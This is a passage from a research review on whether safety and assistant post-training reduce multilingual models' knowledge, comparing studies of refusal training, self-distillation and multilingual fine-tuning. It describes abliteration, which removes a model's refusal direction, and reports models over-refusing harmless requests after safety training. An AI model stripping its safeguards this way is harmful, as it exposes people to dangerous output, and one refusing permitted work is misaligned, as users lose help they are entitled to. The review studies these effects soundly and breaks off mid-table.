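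Post-training isn't necessarily the cause of these failures. *PolyFact* describes a base model that ranked the right answer high in English but low in the target language. In the examples it analyses, training the model to answer consistently across languages moved the target-language answer ahead of the English one. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also finds errors when the model switches to the target language late in its processing, where a wrong answer in that language overtakes the right one. The model may never have learned other facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that how often a fact appears in the training data largely explains whether a model can recall it.

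### Where masking falls short

Some forgetting does come from a lack of capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like their earlier training data. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

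Current models fall across this range. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on at most about 840 tokens per parameter, while some small models have been trained on up to 60,000. But learning more Spanish probably takes more capacity than learning to behave as an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training would cause the same loss.

A model can also quickly relearn an ability that training has damaged. Suppose post-training weakens the link between Tanzania and its capital, Dodoma, until the model scores Dar es Salaam slightly higher. A few examples might be enough to make Dodoma score higher again. In a model already at capacity, post-training could weaken thousands of links in this way, and each might be easy to restore alone even if the model had no room to restore them all.

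A stricter test is whether the old ability can return without losing any of the new one. Palit and colleagues' edit, which removes the strongest direction from the updates, partly passes. It lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had learned some of them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on new ones, so the gain in old facts didn't come entirely from losing new ones.

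Relearning tests are harder to interpret for languages than for invented biographies. Retraining on half of a set of Swahili sentences teaches grammar that also applies to the other half, so a good score on that half wouldn't prove that the grammar had survived. Researchers would need to measure how much faster the model improved than one that had never learned Swahili well. Prompts avoid this problem, but they may just make a task easier, as the native-language cue in Chen and Jumelet's grammar test did for both base and post-trained models.

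Even when a test finds hidden ability, ordinary users may be unable to reach it. Someone asking a question in Swahili is unlikely to add five worked examples or run the question in 13 languages, and can't edit the model's weights. For that person, the ability is lost until the developer changes the model or the software around it.

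## How much of the loss comes from safety training?

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't show which stage of post-training caused a loss. To isolate safety training, researchers have to train one model only to refuse harmful requests and test its other abilities before and after. The studies closest to this design disagree widely. In one, refusal training lowers a model's exam scores in lower-resource languages by about a third of a percentage point. In another, the same kind of training more than halves the Swahili score of a model of the same size.

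### Teaching a model to refuse again

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed by abliteration. This technique finds the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, called the "refusal direction", and deletes it from the model's computations. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 59% of harmful requests, and the 70-billion-parameter model to 68%.

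The researchers then used DPO to teach both models to refuse again. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal as the better answer and a compliant reply as the worse one. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. The main experiment used 2,889 examples per language.

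They tested general knowledge with Global MMLU before and after this training. The table also gives each loss as a share of the score above the 25% expected by chance.

| Languages tested | 8B before | 8B after | Share lost | 70B before | 70B after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-resource | 56.56 | 56.28 | 0.9% | 76.37 | 76.20 | 0.3% |
| Polish, Czech, Lithuanian | 46.51 | 46.16 | 1.6% | 68.53 | 68.19 | 0.8% |
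| Chinese, Korean (not in the training data) | 48.50 | 48.13 | 1.6% | 69.44 | 69.16 | 0.6% |

These losses are tiny compared with those from post-training as a whole. In Chen and Jumelet's grammar test, the largest models lost 7% to 18% of their above-chance accuracy after post-training, depending on the language group. Grammar and exam knowledge are different abilities, so we can't calculate safety training's share of the total loss from these two results. But they give no reason to think that refusals account for most of it.

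The shares follow the pattern that competition for capacity predicts, but they are weak evidence for it because the differences are small and there are no error ranges. The smaller model lost about twice as large a share of its score as the larger one, and the low-resource languages lost about twice as large a share as the high-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, both models lost almost the same number of points, 0.35 and 0.34, so the smaller model's share is larger only because it started with a lower score.

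English-only refusal training did even less damage, leaving the average for Polish, Czech and Lithuanian within 0.01 points of its starting value at both model sizes. A model can therefore learn to refuse from English data without measurably losing knowledge in these languages. The balanced mix used twelve times as many examples, so its slightly larger loss could come from the extra languages or from more training.

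### Safe answers in the wrong language

The choice of training data had larger effects on safety and on the language of the answers. The next table covers only the six low-resource languages. Its last column averages the published scores for each language, because two of the paper's averages don't match those scores.

| Training data | Examples | Harmful answers, 8B | Harmful answers, 70B | Answers in the right language, 8B |
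|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 84.4% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% | 70.3% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 69.3% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% | 49.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 63.9% |

The 70-billion-parameter model answered in the right language almost 100% of the time in the low-resource languages, whatever the training mix. The smaller model did not, and it also answered in the wrong language more often in high-resource languages. After training on all 12 languages, it answered French prompts in French only 22.3% of the time, down from 97.9%.

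Size alone can't explain this, because the smaller model's results varied widely even when its size and the amount of data stayed the same. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained it on one language at a time. It answered 90.9% of Polish prompts in Polish after training on Italian refusals, but only 5.4% after training on the same number of Lithuanian refusals. Training in a language didn't reliably protect that language either. After training on German refusals, the model answered in German 17.0% of the time.

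The training method may be part of the reason. In RefusEU, the better and worse answers are both in the language of the question, so DPO does not directly reward staying in that language. The scores also come from answers to harmful prompts, so a low score may mean that the model learned to refuse in another language, probably English, but can still answer an ordinary question in Polish.

A switch to English might also explain why, after English-only training, the larger model in the table was less safe than the smaller one in the low-resource languages, with 9.1% harmful answers against 3.3%. If limited capacity stopped refusals from spreading to other languages, the larger model should have done better. But the smaller model often left the language of the prompt, and may have fallen back on the refusals it had just learned in English. In Polish, where the smaller model stayed in the right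 language 76% of the time, the two models were about equally safe. In Slovak, where it stayed in the right language only 23% of the time, it gave harmful answers to 3.6% of prompts and the larger model to 13.5%. Czech fits this explanation less well, since the smaller model often switched language there too, but the larger one was still nearly as safe.

The paper describes balanced data as the safest choice at both sizes, but its figures support this only at 70 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the balanced mix produced the most harmful answers of the four, both in the low-resource languages and overall.

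### Fluent but less correct

A separate test used 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether they did what the task asked.

After training on all 12 languages, correctness in the low-resource languages fell from 2.05 to 1.71 in the smaller model and from 4.15 to 3.31 in the larger one. Measured from the lowest possible score of 1, those are losses of 32% and 27%, compared with only 4% and 6% in the high-resource languages. The larger model lost almost as large a share of its correctness in the low-resource languages as the smaller one did.

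The smaller model's figures may be unreliable. For its starting version, the tables give the same scores for fluency as for correctness in all six low-resource languages, so one set is probably a copying error. The larger model's figures don't have this problem, and its correctness score in Latvian fell from 4.04 to 2.58.

Fluency in the low-resource languages rose at both sizes, so a loss of language ability probably doesn't explain the drop in correctness. The models may instead have started refusing or sidestepping harmless tasks, which would hide their ability. A model that did this in good Latvian would score high on fluency and low on correctness. Every example in RefusEU trains the model to refuse, and none includes a harmless request that it should answer. But Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't count refusals of harmless tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

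Much of the smaller model's weakness in these languages also predates the refusal training. Both that model and the original Llama 3.1 8B, which had never lost its refusals, did better when a separate model translated the task into English and the answer back.

### What the starting point hides

Abliteration lets the researchers see clearly how refusals spread from one language to another, but it makes the loss from safety training harder to estimate. Meta had already given both models instruction and safety training. If that training damaged the models' Polish or Latvian, the damage happened before the experiment began, so the results don't include it.

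Relearning to refuse is probably also easier than learning to refuse for the first time. Abliteration deletes one direction, and the model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in other ways. If so, DPO only had to reconnect that distinction to refusals. The losses on Global MMLU are therefore best interpreted as the effect of restoring refusals. Teaching refusals to a base model may cause larger losses.

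Another weakness of the comparison between sizes is that the two starting models, NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated, are separate community releases, so they may differ in more than size. The smaller one already had a problem with language consistency, answering in the right language 84.4% of the time in the low-resource languages, compared with 99.7% for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Marchisio and colleagues found a gap of more than 50 points in language consistency between two Llama models of the same size, so a difference in earlier training could produce the whole effect.

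The smaller starting model also scored 1.2 points below the original on Global MMLU in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian. That gap is more than three times what it lost when it was trained to refuse again. If refusals had been hiding knowledge on this test, removing them should have raised the score.

### One model, very different losses

Other experiments start from ordinary instruction-tuned models with their refusals intact and try to extend their safety to more languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen ways of doing this. It used harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and measured general knowledge on MMMLU, another multilingual version of the MMLU exam.

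Supervised training and DPO both need example answers, which the researchers generated with GPT-4o. *MPO* (2025) introduced a method that also uses pairs of safe and unsafe answers. It measures how strongly a model prefers the safe answer in its dominant language, usually English, and trains the model to show the same preference in other languages.

Qin and colleagues propose self-distillation, which needs no example answers. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali, together with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. A second copy, the student, receives only the Bengali prompt. Training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's. The two are compared on answers generated by the student in the on-policy version and by the teacher in the off-policy version.

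The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Failed answers are harmful or unusable replies to the harmful prompts in the MultiJail test, averaged over ten languages. The other columns are MMMLU scores.

| Training | Failed answers | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 55.1 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Supervised, on safe answers | 8.5% | 18.5 | 25.4 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 17.7 |
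| DPO | 8.4% | 53.0 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 13.0 | 41.5 |
| Matching the English preference | 11.8% | 55.0 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 30.2 | 47.9 |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 2.9% | 53.8 | 37.8 | 34.1 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 2.0% | 55.1 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 30.5 | 48.2 |

The on-policy row shows that the model could become much safer and keep nearly all its Swahili and Yoruba scores, so it must have had the capacity for both. The results in the DPO row seem to fit the capacity explanation only when looked at alone. English fell by less than a point, from 62.5 to 61.6, while Swahili fell by 19 points and Yoruba by almost 18.

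An experiment with the teacher's instructions supports this conclusion. When the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the instruction to reason, Llama's average MMMLU score fell to 18.6. Llama was also less safe, with 11.6% of its answers failing. This version of Llama learned less about safety but lost more of its general score, which is the opposite of what a trade-off over limited capacity would produce.

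The DPO scores in Swahili and Yoruba are also well below the 25% expected from guessing, so forgetting alone can't explain them. Llama must either have often failed to give a usable answer or have systematically chosen wrong options.

A maths test suggests that the model still understood Swahili after DPO. On MGSM, a set of 250 school problems in which the model writes out its reasoning, Llama's Swahili score rose from 30.4% to 34.8%. That would be very unlikely if the model had lost half its Swahili. Bengali also rose slightly, but Thai fell from 60.4% to 46.8% and Telugu from 33.2% to 19.2%. Neither Thai nor Telugu was in the training data, and the scores don't show whether the model reasoned badly or answered in the wrong form.

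Some scores from before safety training were also misleadingly low. Qwen3 8B solved 51.6% of the English maths problems before the training and 84.0% after on-policy self-distillation on harmful prompts. Training on these prompts can't have taught it that much maths, so the first test must have underestimated the ability it already had.

### Why the same method has different costs

The same DPO data barely affected Qwen2.5 7B. Its average MMMLU score fell from 58.3 to 58.0 and its Swahili score from 34.9 to 34.6. Qwen is slightly smaller than Llama 3 8B, so the larger loss in Llama can't come from having fewer parameters.

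The loss from DPO also varied between studies. It lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 5.5 points in German, which was not in Qin and colleagues' training data. In RefusEU, balanced DPO training lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's German score by 0.06 points. The tests differ in format, but at least two other differences may also explain the gap. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained with a learning rate of one millionth, while Qin and colleagues searched rates up to twenty times as high. Krasnodębska and colleagues also used answers from a larger Llama model, whose style may have been easier for the smaller one to learn than GPT-4o's.

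Learning from familiar text could also explain why on-policy self-distillation does so little damage. The student trains on its own answers, so it doesn't have to learn another model's style along with the new behaviour, and smaller changes to the weights would be enough. This is consistent with the overwriting explanation, but Qin and colleagues didn't report how much the weights changed.

Two other methods aim for the same result. *MPO* reports that matching the English preference improved safety in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 without compromising general multilingual ability. The scores above support this for Llama 3, where Swahili fell by only half a point. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a consistency loss to ordinary safety training. This loss penalises the model when its internal representations of the same prompt in different languages point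 in different directions. The method needs translated prompts but no answers in low-resource languages. The paper reports improved safety in several languages with limited impact on general ability.

These methods extend one behaviour to many languages, which should take less capacity than learning it separately in each. The shared safety neurons described earlier also support this. On-policy self-distillation reduced Llama's failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the training data contained no Swahili.

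### Safety data mixed with general instructions

Larger losses appear when researchers add general instruction data to the safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes how to turn English prompts into safety examples in 44 languages. A model replaces the harmful words in each prompt with labelled blanks, translates the harmless template that remains, and fills the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produces similar requests that a model should answer.

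The researchers fine-tuned several models on these examples mixed with general instructions, then applied DPO. The next table shows the results for three instruction-tuned models. MMLU tests knowledge and GSM8K tests school maths, both in English.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | MMLU, before → supervised → DPO | GSM8K, before → supervised → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
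| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |

Llama lost 18% of its above-chance score on MMLU, far more than it lost in RefusEU. But most of the loss came in the supervised stage, which also retrained the model on general instructions. The researchers suspect that the quality of those instructions caused part of the drop in maths. DPO, which came afterwards, changed the scores much less and sometimes raised them. The figures therefore don't measure the effect of safety data alone, and English tests don't show whether scores fell more in other languages.

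The experiment does show how safety training can mask ability, because a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model knows the answer. Llama refused 4.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones before the supervised stage, 14.1% after it, and 5.3% after DPO. For Olmo 3, the rates were 2.7%, 28.4% and 19.8%.

### Weak language ability limits safety

Safety can also depend on how well a model handles a language. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated harmful prompts and gave them to GPT-4. Among its relevant answers, 0% to 2% were harmful in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in low-resource languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. GPT-4 also gave more irrelevant answers in the low-resource languages.

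To test whether training could close the gap, they translated a safety dataset into ten languages, half of them low-resource, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on it. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful. The last row is Meta's post-trained model, whose training data Meta didn't disclose.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
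|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised safety training | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Supervised training, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The base model was almost equally unsafe in high- and low-resource languages, so safety training created most of the gap by helping high-resource languages more. The researchers translated the same safety examples into every language, so unequal amounts of safety data can't explain the gap in their own runs. Training on a single low-resource language didn't help.

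RLHF failed because the reward model gave the language model no useful signal in the low-resource languages. There it picked the safer of two answers only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 63.3% in the high-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues blame the scarcity of text in low-resource languages during pretraining. This is plausible, but their direct test gives it little support. They repeated the supervised training on a version of Llama 2 that had received extra multilingual pretraining, and harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both low- and high-resource languages. If the explanation were right, the low-resource languages should have improved more. Machine translation may also have contributed, since the training data, the test prompts and the translated answers all passed through one fairly small translation model.

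In a side experiment that bears on capacity, they found that full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a general conversation test from 4.78 to 4.34 out of 10. Training a small set of added weights instead raised it to 5.00, with almost the same safety in the low-resource languages. Full fine-tuning had evidently changed more than the new behaviour required.

Newer models have improved on the pessimistic result for some languages, as Llama 3 did in Swahili, but weak language ability still limits what safety training can achieve. Before training, 94.9% of Qwen3 8B's answers to harmful Swahili prompts failed the safety test. After off-policy self-distillation, 63.8% still failed, but only 6.7% were harmful. The other 57.1% were unusable because they were irrelevant or didn't form natural sentences. Qin and colleagues found that the model had reasoned safely in English and then failed to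 write a valid answer in Swahili. More safety data wouldn't fix that, because the model's Swahili has to improve first.

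## Does adding languages to fine-tuning crowd out the others?

Studies of safety training often change the data, the method and the languages together, making it hard to tell whether a loss comes from limited capacity. A more direct test is to fine-tune a model on one language, then repeat the training with more languages while keeping the amount of data in each language constant. If the model is short of capacity, each added language should lower scores in the languages already in the mix, and the drop should be largest in small models. As in multilingual pretraining, such a drop is unlikely to come from overwriting but could come from interference between languages.

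### Adding a second language

Dhaliwal and colleagues tested this with 220 training runs, one for each combination of 22 language mixtures, two tasks and five base models. The models were Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. The tasks were school maths and API calling, in which a model turns a user's request into a command for another program. An API call counts as correct only if the command and all its details match the reference exactly.

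The mixtures contained up to ten languages. Each language had translations of the same examples, 10,000 in maths and about 3,000 in API calling, so adding a language added no new problems. The researchers tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, and in Telugu, which was not in any of the mixtures.

The table compares models trained on English and one other language with models trained on English alone. Gains are medians, in percentage points.

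| Language of the test | Gain in maths | Gain in API calling | Comparisons won by the two-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4 | 0.9 | 75% |
| The added language | 8.4 | 9.3 | 88% |
| Languages in neither model's training data | 1.6 | 3.4 | 74% |

English improved slightly when a second language was added, whereas it should have got worse if the models had been short of capacity. But the evidence for an improvement is weaker than the win rate suggests. The median gain in English is eight or nine of 250 maths problems and three or four of 399 API requests. The comparisons also reuse the same few English-only models, so one that turned out badly by chance would count as several wins for the models trained on two languages. It is safer to conclude that the second language did not harm English.

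A second language also doubles the number of training examples, which could help by itself. Dhaliwal and colleagues reduced this problem by letting every run make up to six passes through its data and keeping the version that did best on separate validation examples. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, tested the effect of extra data more directly by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems. The model averaged 54.2% across eleven languages after training on 1,000 English problems. Doubling the English problems raised this to 55.8%, while adding Russian translations of the original 1,000 raised it to 57.9%. More data therefore explains less than half of the gain from adding Russian.

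In that experiment, however, the published averages imply that the English score fell from 79.2% to 78.4% when Russian was added, or about four problems in a test of 500. Such a small drop could easily be noise, but it is another reason not to expect a second language to improve English scores.

### Up to ten training languages

As Dhaliwal and colleagues added more languages, scores in low-resource languages generally kept rising, while scores in high-resource languages levelled off. In a regression across all their results, going from one training language to ten is associated with a gain of about 3.6 points, and including the test language in training is associated with a gain of another nine.

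The regression can't be used to test whether small models run out of capacity, because it assumes that the benefit of more languages is the same at every model size and never turns into a loss. The separate results for each model are more useful, and they include one clear decline. In API calling, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model improved with up to four training languages on high-resource test languages and up to five on low-resource ones, then got slightly worse.

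Limited capacity predicts this decline, and it occurred in the smallest model, but in only one of ten combinations of model and task. The same model showed no such decline in maths, even though each added language brought over three times as many examples there. Dhaliwal and colleagues advise limiting the number of languages for models of up to 1 billion parameters on structured tasks such as API calling. Their evidence comes from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, since the 1-billion-parameter Gemma showed no clear decline.

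Added languages may use little of a model's capacity because the model learns most of the skill once and applies it in all of them. To test this, the researchers left the test language out of the larger mixtures. Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, when trained on six or nine other languages, were never significantly worse in Spanish or Japanese than models trained on English and the test language. Leaving English out of these mixtures didn't cause a significant loss either. However, the test sets were so small that a difference of a few points might not reach significance.

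Bengali and Swahili depended more on having their own data. With nine other languages in the training mix, the models matched direct training in 62.5% of comparisons and never beat it.

A model also has less to learn in fine-tuning than in pretraining. If it already knows Spanish, for example, it only has to apply a new skill in Spanish, without having to learn the vocabulary and grammar too. Even in pretraining, Foroutan and colleagues added hundreds of languages in their natural proportions without making the model's English worse.

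### Beyond ten languages

Ten languages may be too few to use up a model's capacity. In *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, Ji and Chen (2024) trained 52 versions of BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. They added one language at a time, from one to 52, and kept the number of instructions per language equal. They then gave each version three multiple-choice tests of common sense. Average accuracy rose on two tests as languages were added, with diminishing returns, and fluctuated on the third.

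Performance in some languages got worse, however. On one test, the correlation between the number of training languages and accuracy was −0.80 in Tamil and −0.50 in Vietnamese, excluding one unusually poor run. On another, the model did best in both English and Chinese when it was trained on English instructions alone.

These declines might be a sign of crowding, but they could have other causes. Ji and Chen tested only one model size, so we can't tell whether a larger model would have avoided the declines. They added most languages in alphabetical order, so the effect of the number of languages is hard to separate from the effect of particular ones. They also increased the batch size, the number of examples behind each update to the weights, from 256 to 1,280 as the data grew. The Chinese result is especially hard to explain by a lack of room, because Chinese was the first language they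 added. A 7-billion-parameter model with room for text in dozens of languages is unlikely to run out of it when instructions in a second language are added.

Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model to reason in 45 languages and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They report that adding languages maintained accuracy in those already covered, and argue that the curse of multilinguality does not apply to reasoning. But their controlled comparisons used a subset of ten languages besides English, with at most 5,000 reasoning examples in each. This is good evidence that a small model can be trained on a little reasoning data in ten more languages without losing accuracy in the others, but weaker evidence for 45 languages or larger amounts of data.

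Preference training seems to benefit from more languages too. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) reports that the gains in an 8-billion-parameter model grew with the number of languages and the number of examples, and extended to languages outside the training data.

### Adding languages or replacing English

Some earlier work found that fine-tuning on more languages does lower performance in English. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on about 4,600 instructions. They kept the total constant and replaced a growing share of the English examples with translations, until all twelve languages had equal shares. Replacing only about 40 examples clearly improved performance in the other languages. The English score fell as they replaced more of the English examples.

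That loss may come from the missing English data rather than limited capacity, since English keeps only a twelfth of its original examples. Dhaliwal and colleagues instead added languages while keeping the English data the same, so we would expect a loss only if capacity were limited.

Other results from the same experiment are evidence against a lack of capacity. When the training examples were split equally among the twelve languages, the multilingual model did about as well as or better than single-language models in eight of them, even though each single-language model had twelve times as many examples in its language. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, similarly found that one multilingual model was as good as or better than a separate model for each language when the computation was equal.

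Dhaliwal and colleagues also cite *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) for the possible loss in English performance, but that study found none. It replaced English conversations with conversations in up to five other languages, 200 per language, and English performance stayed level on all five tasks. The most multilingual mixture still contained about 2,200 of the original 3,200 English conversations.

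The contrast makes sense if less English training caused the loss in PaLM 2. However, the studies are not directly comparable because they used different models and training methods. Kew and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, kept 10,000 English instructions in every run and added as many as 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings for English.

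| Base model | English data only | With 5,000 examples in each added language |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23, 7 billion parameters | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Aya 23, 35 billion | 4.58 | 4.49 |

The only decline was in the largest model, the opposite of what competition for capacity predicts, and it is small enough to be noise.

Adding tasks hurt performance more than adding languages did. When the researchers trained one model on maths, summarisation and general instructions together, the best maths score of the 7-billion-parameter model fell by 8%, while the 35-billion-parameter model matched its earlier best of 68%. However, the combined mix contained only half as many English maths examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding tasks. The smaller model may have lacked capacity, or the larger model may simply have needed fewer maths examples.

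### What a gain on one skill leaves out

Most of these experiments measure how well a model learns the skill it is being taught. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained models on maths and tested them on maths. A model could have learned to solve problems in ten languages and lost factual knowledge in several of them, and the test would not have detected the loss. Their models also learned one task at a time, and neither task involved refusing harmful requests. The absence of crowding therefore shows that models with a billion or more parameters have room for a narrow skill in ten languages. Assistant training covers many more skills and could still displace knowledge that these tests did not measure.

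Losses are even harder to see when fine-tuning starts from base models, because they have so much room to improve. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead started from Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained extensively in maths. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions from another source and tested it on 70 competition problems.

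English accuracy fell from 86.2% to 74.1% after training on new solutions in six languages, and to 74.5% after training on new solutions in English alone. Five other versions, each trained on one other language, scored between 73.7% and 76.2%. These similar scores suggest that the languages were not competing for capacity, because competition should have made the six-language model clearly worse than the others, especially since it trained on over four times as much data.

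Li and colleagues suggest that the new solutions overwrote some of the earlier maths training. They didn't test that explanation directly, and the runs differed in batch size. But the experiment shows that fine-tuning can cause a substantial loss that hardly depends on how many languages the data covers.

### Forgetting languages that are left out

English post-training raises a different problem from adding languages, because most languages are missing from its data. Liu and Niehues (2025) studied what happens to missing languages in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. They fine-tuned models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on language combinations that were not in the training data. The models included two dedicated translation systems, with 175 million and 615 million parameters, and versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama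 3 with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

Larger models forgot less, and more fine-tuning data caused more forgetting. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, scores barely changed. With 120,000, some began to fall, and with 1.2 million the losses were severe. All three explanations are consistent with the effect of data, since more data gives a model more to store and can also change its weights and habits more.

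The method of specifying the output language also mattered. The dedicated translation systems use a special marker for each language, and if fine-tuning never includes the marker for Indonesian, the model can stop responding to it properly. Qwen and Llama instead receive an ordinary instruction, such as a request to translate from English into Indonesian.

To separate this from other differences between the models, Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model both ways. They tested it on translation into Indonesian, which was missing from the training data, and scored the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The average COMET score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions but fell to 60.9 with markers. BLEU scores fell in both cases, though less with instructions. Instructions therefore reduced the damage but may not have prevented all of it.

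After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had a different weakness. It often translated into the wrong language when asked to go from, say, German to Czech. Its fine-tuning data had paired Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese with English, but never with one another. Liu and Niehues explain that the model had learned to associate German source text with English output. They repeated the fine-tuning with the instructions written in the target language.

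| Llama 3 8B on pairs missing from the training data | COMET | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.8 | 85.1% |
| After fine-tuning with English instructions | 57.2 | 22.1% |
| After fine-tuning with instructions in the target language | 70.9 | 82.0% |

Both fine-tuned versions were the same size and were trained on the same sentence pairs, so limited capacity can't explain why only one got worse. The many answers in the wrong language suggest masking. But the better version was trained differently, so its success does not prove that the worse one kept its full ability to translate into Czech.

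Even the 175-million-parameter translation system could avoid some of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on missing language pairs from 60.5 to 53.0. When training also encouraged similar internal representations for sentences with the same meaning, the score ended above 60.5. This method did not help with target languages that were entirely missing from the data, and scores for those still fell by more than ten points.

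In Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA led to about as much forgetting as training all the weights. LoRA leaves the original weights intact, but the weights it adds still change the model's output, and a small change can be enough to make it answer in English too often. Earlier research had found that LoRA reduces forgetting when models learn programming or maths. Liu and Niehues suggest that translation requires a smaller change to the model, so there is less forgetting for LoRA to prevent. Their LoRA runs also used a learning rate five times as high as full fine-tuning did, so the comparison doesn't rule out that LoRA would reduce forgetting at a lower rate.

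## Do larger models lose less?

If alignment training and languages compete for capacity, larger models should lose less. The first studies of the alignment tax found this pattern in English. Later studies of fine-tuning found either that size had no effect or that larger models lost more. Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in their training data, their learning rates and how well they had learned the material before fine-tuning, and each of these can change how much they forget.

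### The first measurements of the tax

Askell and colleagues compared seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before each test question, they put a long prompt with 14 invented conversations showing how an assistant should behave, instead of training the models to behave that way. Small models usually did worse with the prompt, while large models did about equally well with or without it. The researchers suggest that the prompt confused the small models.

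The prompt left the weights unchanged, so the small models can't have lost stored knowledge. They may have been unable to handle 4,600 words of unrelated conversation. An alignment tax can therefore shrink as models get larger even when training has displaced nothing.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models of different sizes with RLHF and averaged their results on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models got much worse. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples, and did as well as before when it included them.

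Since the gain disappeared when the prompt included examples, RLHF probably helped the large models recognise what kind of answer a question required, and didn't add knowledge. They beat their base models on every test except TriviaQA, which measures factual recall. Even large models may therefore have lost some facts while their average score rose.

Bai and colleagues expect that these results are partly due to larger models forgetting less, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it. The seven tests were also all in English, so a model could show an alignment bonus on them and still lose ability in Swahili.

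### When larger models forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite trend in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that had already been instruction-tuned, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from a model's starting score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, forgetting rose from 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% at 7.1 billion.

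They suggest that the larger models had more to lose. We can check this against their published scores. The table shows results for MMLU and for RACE, a reading comprehension exam. Questions on both tests have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Parameters | MMLU, before → after | RACE, before → after | Share of above-chance RACE score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
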